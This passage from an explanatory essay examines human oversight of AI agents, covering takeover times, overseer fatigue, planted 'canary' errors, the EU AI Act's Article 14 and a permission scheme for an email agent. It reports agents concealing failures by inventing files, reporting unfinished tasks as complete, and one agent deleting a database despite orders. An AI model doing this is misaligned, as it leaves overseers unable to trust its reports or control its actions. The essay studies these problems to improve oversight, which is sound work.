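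Supervisors who have not followed a run will need minutes to understand it. Drivers took up to 40 seconds to steady a car, and a nuclear crew may need ten minutes to diagnose a fault. An agent's run can involve much more to take in than a stretch of road. The longest one in 1,000 Claude Code turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. At the typical pace in the *TraceLab* logs, a 45-minute run has about 95 steps, and reading all its output would take about an hour.

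Overseers don't read everything an agent produces. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. This saves time, but developers who do it miss any departure from the plan. The prediction that people need minutes to take over from an agent is an informed guess, since researchers have hardly measured takeover times for agents. To test it, they could stop long runs at random and ask people who had been doing something else what the agent had done and what it should do next. If most answered correctly within 30 seconds, perhaps with the help of a good summary, the prediction would be wrong.

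The last prediction, that people revise an agent's goals better between runs than during them, has the least support. Drone operators who could see future busy periods kept rearranging the whole mission while urgent problems waited. Among people who interrupted Claude Code, only 5% did so to change what they wanted, but this figure doesn't measure how well they made those changes. A typical turn also lasts only 45 seconds, so a user can easily wait until it ends. An experiment could let some users change their instructions at any time and others only between runs. If the first group got better results, the prediction would be wrong. That seems quite possible for long runs, because someone who notices after ten minutes that the agent has misunderstood the goal has little reason to wait another half hour to correct it.

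### How far the analogy with older automation holds

Agents are in some ways much easier to supervise than cars. Most can pause for an hour with little harm, while a moving car can't wait for its driver to think. Agents can also work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside damage, and their owners can often restore an earlier version of the work. Of nearly a million actions taken by customers' agents using Anthropic's models, an AI model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Asking for approval of only those would mean one prompt per 125 actions.

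That figure is less reassuring for an email agent. Software work made up nearly half of the sample, and a developer can usually undo an edit to a file, but a sent message can't be undone. The system would also have to recognise an irreversible action before the agent took it.

An agent can also ask for help, and Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. A designer who uses pauses well can still give an overseer far more time to act than a driver has, so takeover times from driving are a poor guide to how quickly such an overseer must act.

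Other differences make agents harder to supervise. Pilots can check their altitude against a correct value, and an alarm warns them of a stall, but nothing alerts an overseer when a well-written report reaches a false conclusion. Agents also produce accounts of their own work, and these can be wrong. A faulty gauge can mislead a pilot too, but an agent can add a plausible explanation. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which live agents reported unfinished tasks as complete.

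Overseers of AI agents will therefore probably have more time than the older research predicts, but more trouble recognising errors.

### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that people who supervise agents for long periods lose the attention, judgement and knowledge of the work that they need to supervise well. New workers may never acquire that knowledge, because the agent does the tasks they would have learned it from.

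The evidence for fading attention within a session is good, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is mixed, as the two colonoscopy studies showed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which brain recordings showed reduced connectivity between regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study was about writing, and reduced connectivity doesn't establish that someone will miss an agent's mistakes.

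They also describe a feedback loop that ordinary autopilots don't have. Developers may train the next version of an agent on people's approvals. If tired overseers approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training will favour such plans, which are then even easier to approve without thought. This is a reasonable concern for any developer who treats approval as proof of good work, but so far it is a hypothesis.

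Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise during a long, changing plan. They add that users already report trouble staying engaged, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

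The first reply shows that the job is harder, but people may still be able to learn it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants found far more silent errors after they learned which of their earlier solutions had failed. Whether people adapt may therefore depend on whether they find out about their mistakes. Someone who wrongly approves a command and sees no bad result concludes that approving it was fine.

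Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs help, but disagree with those who expect them to solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and no display eliminates fatigue. They add that nobody has yet demonstrated the well-aligned agents that some people think will make oversight unnecessary.

Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include asking for approval only of consequential actions, reviewing related changes as a batch, and rotating people between tasks. They also suggest planting errors, called "canaries", to see whether the overseer catches them. Canaries would give overseers the feedback they otherwise lack, and might keep them alert by making failures less rare. Ten canaries are enough for a rough test, since a reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average would catch nine or more of the ten only about one time in 20. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge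 that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results.

### Control before and after the run

Baum and colleagues propose that, for anticipatory oversight, the owner write down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations that should guide it in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision to a person.

When she reviews a run to revise these instructions, she can catch problems that nobody would see in a single action. In their example, the research leader's agent declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares about supervising students but never wrote that down, and she notices the omission only when she sees the pattern.

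Inspecting a random sample of an agent's actions works better for finding recurring faults than rare disasters. If a fault affects 5% of the actions, someone who reads 59 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. For a fault that affects one action in 1,000, she would have to read about 3,000 to have the same chance.

Baum and colleagues list four ways their scheme can fail, and there is already evidence for most of them. First, the owner may leave out something important. In Yan's experiment, participants who set rules in advance mostly chose "ask", which only postponed the decision. Second, the system may fail to turn the instructions into a form the agent can use. Third, the agent may not follow them, as when the PocketOS agent deleted a database despite its orders. Fourth, the logs may not be read properly, which is a real risk given how dull the university tutors found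 that work. Yan's participants set their rules only once and never revised them, so the experiment did not test the whole cycle.

Another objection is that written goals and inspection records may create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues accept that such records can end up being kept only to satisfy a regulator. They think their requirements make empty oversight easier to recognise but can't prevent it. They also admit that the scheme requires regular time and attention from the owner. They developed it for one person in charge, not for several people or agents sharing control.

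In their view, the owner must answer for harm within her responsibilities even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. She owes an explanation but doesn't necessarily deserve blame, which is fairer than blaming her for missing one message among hundreds.

They conclude that an owner should not deploy a high-risk agent until it can be made to follow such instructions and its actions can be checked against them. They think the record of current agents suggests that these conditions are not being met.

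### Being able to intervene

Anthropic draws a more permissive conclusion from its usage records. It argues that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that lawmakers should not require approval of every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, since the agents it sells are more convenient with fewer approval prompts. But Yan's participants also let many unwanted actions through, so the case against universal approval does not depend on Anthropic's claims.

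People who stop approving each action may not still be able to intervene. To do so, they need a working button, and they need to be paying attention and understand what the agent is doing. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, and suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Even so, people were less involved in the tasks where errors are probably hardest to spot.

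Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. In other fields, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic's position is therefore best supported for coding. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for actions that need judgement, so they and Anthropic disagree mainly about whether users who step back keep watching closely enough.

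### Rules that require human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents on algorithms in government, such as those that advise judges on whether to release a defendant before trial. He concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable while shifting the blame to low-level staff.

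Unreliable oversight can be better than none, because catching even some errors prevents some harm. Green's second point explains how it could be worse. Suppose an overseer catches 40% of a system's errors, but the agency, reassured by the promise of oversight, adopts a system that makes twice as many errors as the one it would otherwise have used. Then 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as many errors get through as the other system would have made. At that catch rate, oversight does net harm if it leads the agency to adopt a system that makes more than about 1.67 times as many errors.

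Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before they start. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft EU AI Act, similarly recommends using human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that specific case. This is a sound standard for agents too. However, Green studied algorithms that produce one prediction or decision at a time, and his critique applies most directly to permission prompts. It applies less to sandboxes and backups, which work even if the overseer misses an error.

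### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, while one that only manages its owner's email normally would not. Under the current text, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

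- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives these dates. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, confirms that the amendment that postponed the duties is in force.

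According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Developers can meet some of these requirements by building a stop control that works even if the agent ignores messages, and by delaying actions long enough for someone to reverse a decision. People can also learn a system's known limits.

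Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. Students whom Skitka taught about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the system failed to announce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on developers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A worker who knows about the bias may still have no time to check for errors with 300 files to clear by evening.

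Detecting unexpected performance is the hardest requirement. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed to resolve most silent errors, even in short tasks. This suggests that people can have the information and controls that Article 14 describes and still miss many errors in open-ended work. It is uncertain whether the developer would have complied in that case, because the article requires both that overseers be "enabled" to detect unexpected performance and that oversight be effective.

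Two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but they worked side by side with the same aid. Separate checks should help more if the second person doesn't see the first person's answer.

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 and may be necessary for agents. It can't satisfy the article on its own, because the article also requires that overseers be able to monitor the system and stop it during use. Their scheme allows for this by having the agent call in a person under conditions set beforehand.

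### Dividing the work of one email agent

The research leader's email agent isn't high-risk in the legal sense, but she still has to decide what it may do. Liu and Xu propose giving AI full authority over low-risk tasks, having people supervise its proposals for moderate-risk ones, and leaving high-risk decisions to people. Risk is a good starting point, but she also needs to consider whether she can undo an action and whether she could recognise a bad one.

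| Action | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sort and archive messages | The agent acts, and she can undo it for 30 days | Mistakes are cheap to reverse |
| Schedule or move meetings | The agent acts, and she reviews the pattern weekly | One mistake matters little, but a pattern may matter |
| Send routine replies to colleagues | The reply goes out after an hour unless she vetoes it | Most drafts are fine, and an hour's delay does little harm |
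| Answer journalists or send out unpublished work | The agent waits for approval | She can't take it back |
| Refuse a student's request for supervision | The agent waits for approval | The decision depends on her own priorities |
| Delete messages permanently or change its own permissions | The agent has no access | It rarely needs to, and the damage could be severe |

Suppose an agent handles 240 items a day. Approving all of them at 20 seconds each would take its overseer 80 minutes. If only six need approval, she can spend two minutes on each and finish in 12 minutes.

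The one-hour hold suits someone who usually checks the queue within 20 minutes. With the spread assumed earlier, she would respond within the hour about 97% of the time. But if she were on a long flight, every draft would go out unread. If she hasn't opened the queue that day, the system should therefore keep the drafts until she does.

The mail system should enforce these limits, because an agent can ignore an instruction. Simple software can block attachments from the manuscripts folder or messages to addresses outside the university, but it can't tell whether a friendly note to a colleague reveals something confidential. An AI model could look for such notes and send them for approval, but it would miss some, and the one-hour hold would be the only protection against those.

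The approval screen should show every recipient and attachment as well as the text. For students' requests, it could have her enter her decision before it shows the agent's draft. The airline pilots who were shown the computer's route first explored fewer alternatives in one case but not in another, so this is worth trying, though it may not justify the extra effort for every message.

Once a week, she could read 59 randomly chosen items, which would take about 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, and check how many requests from students, colleagues and journalists the agent had declined. The system could also plant one bad draft a week among those awaiting her approval and block it from being sent. If she approved several of the first ten planted drafts, she would be better off writing her own replies to journalists.
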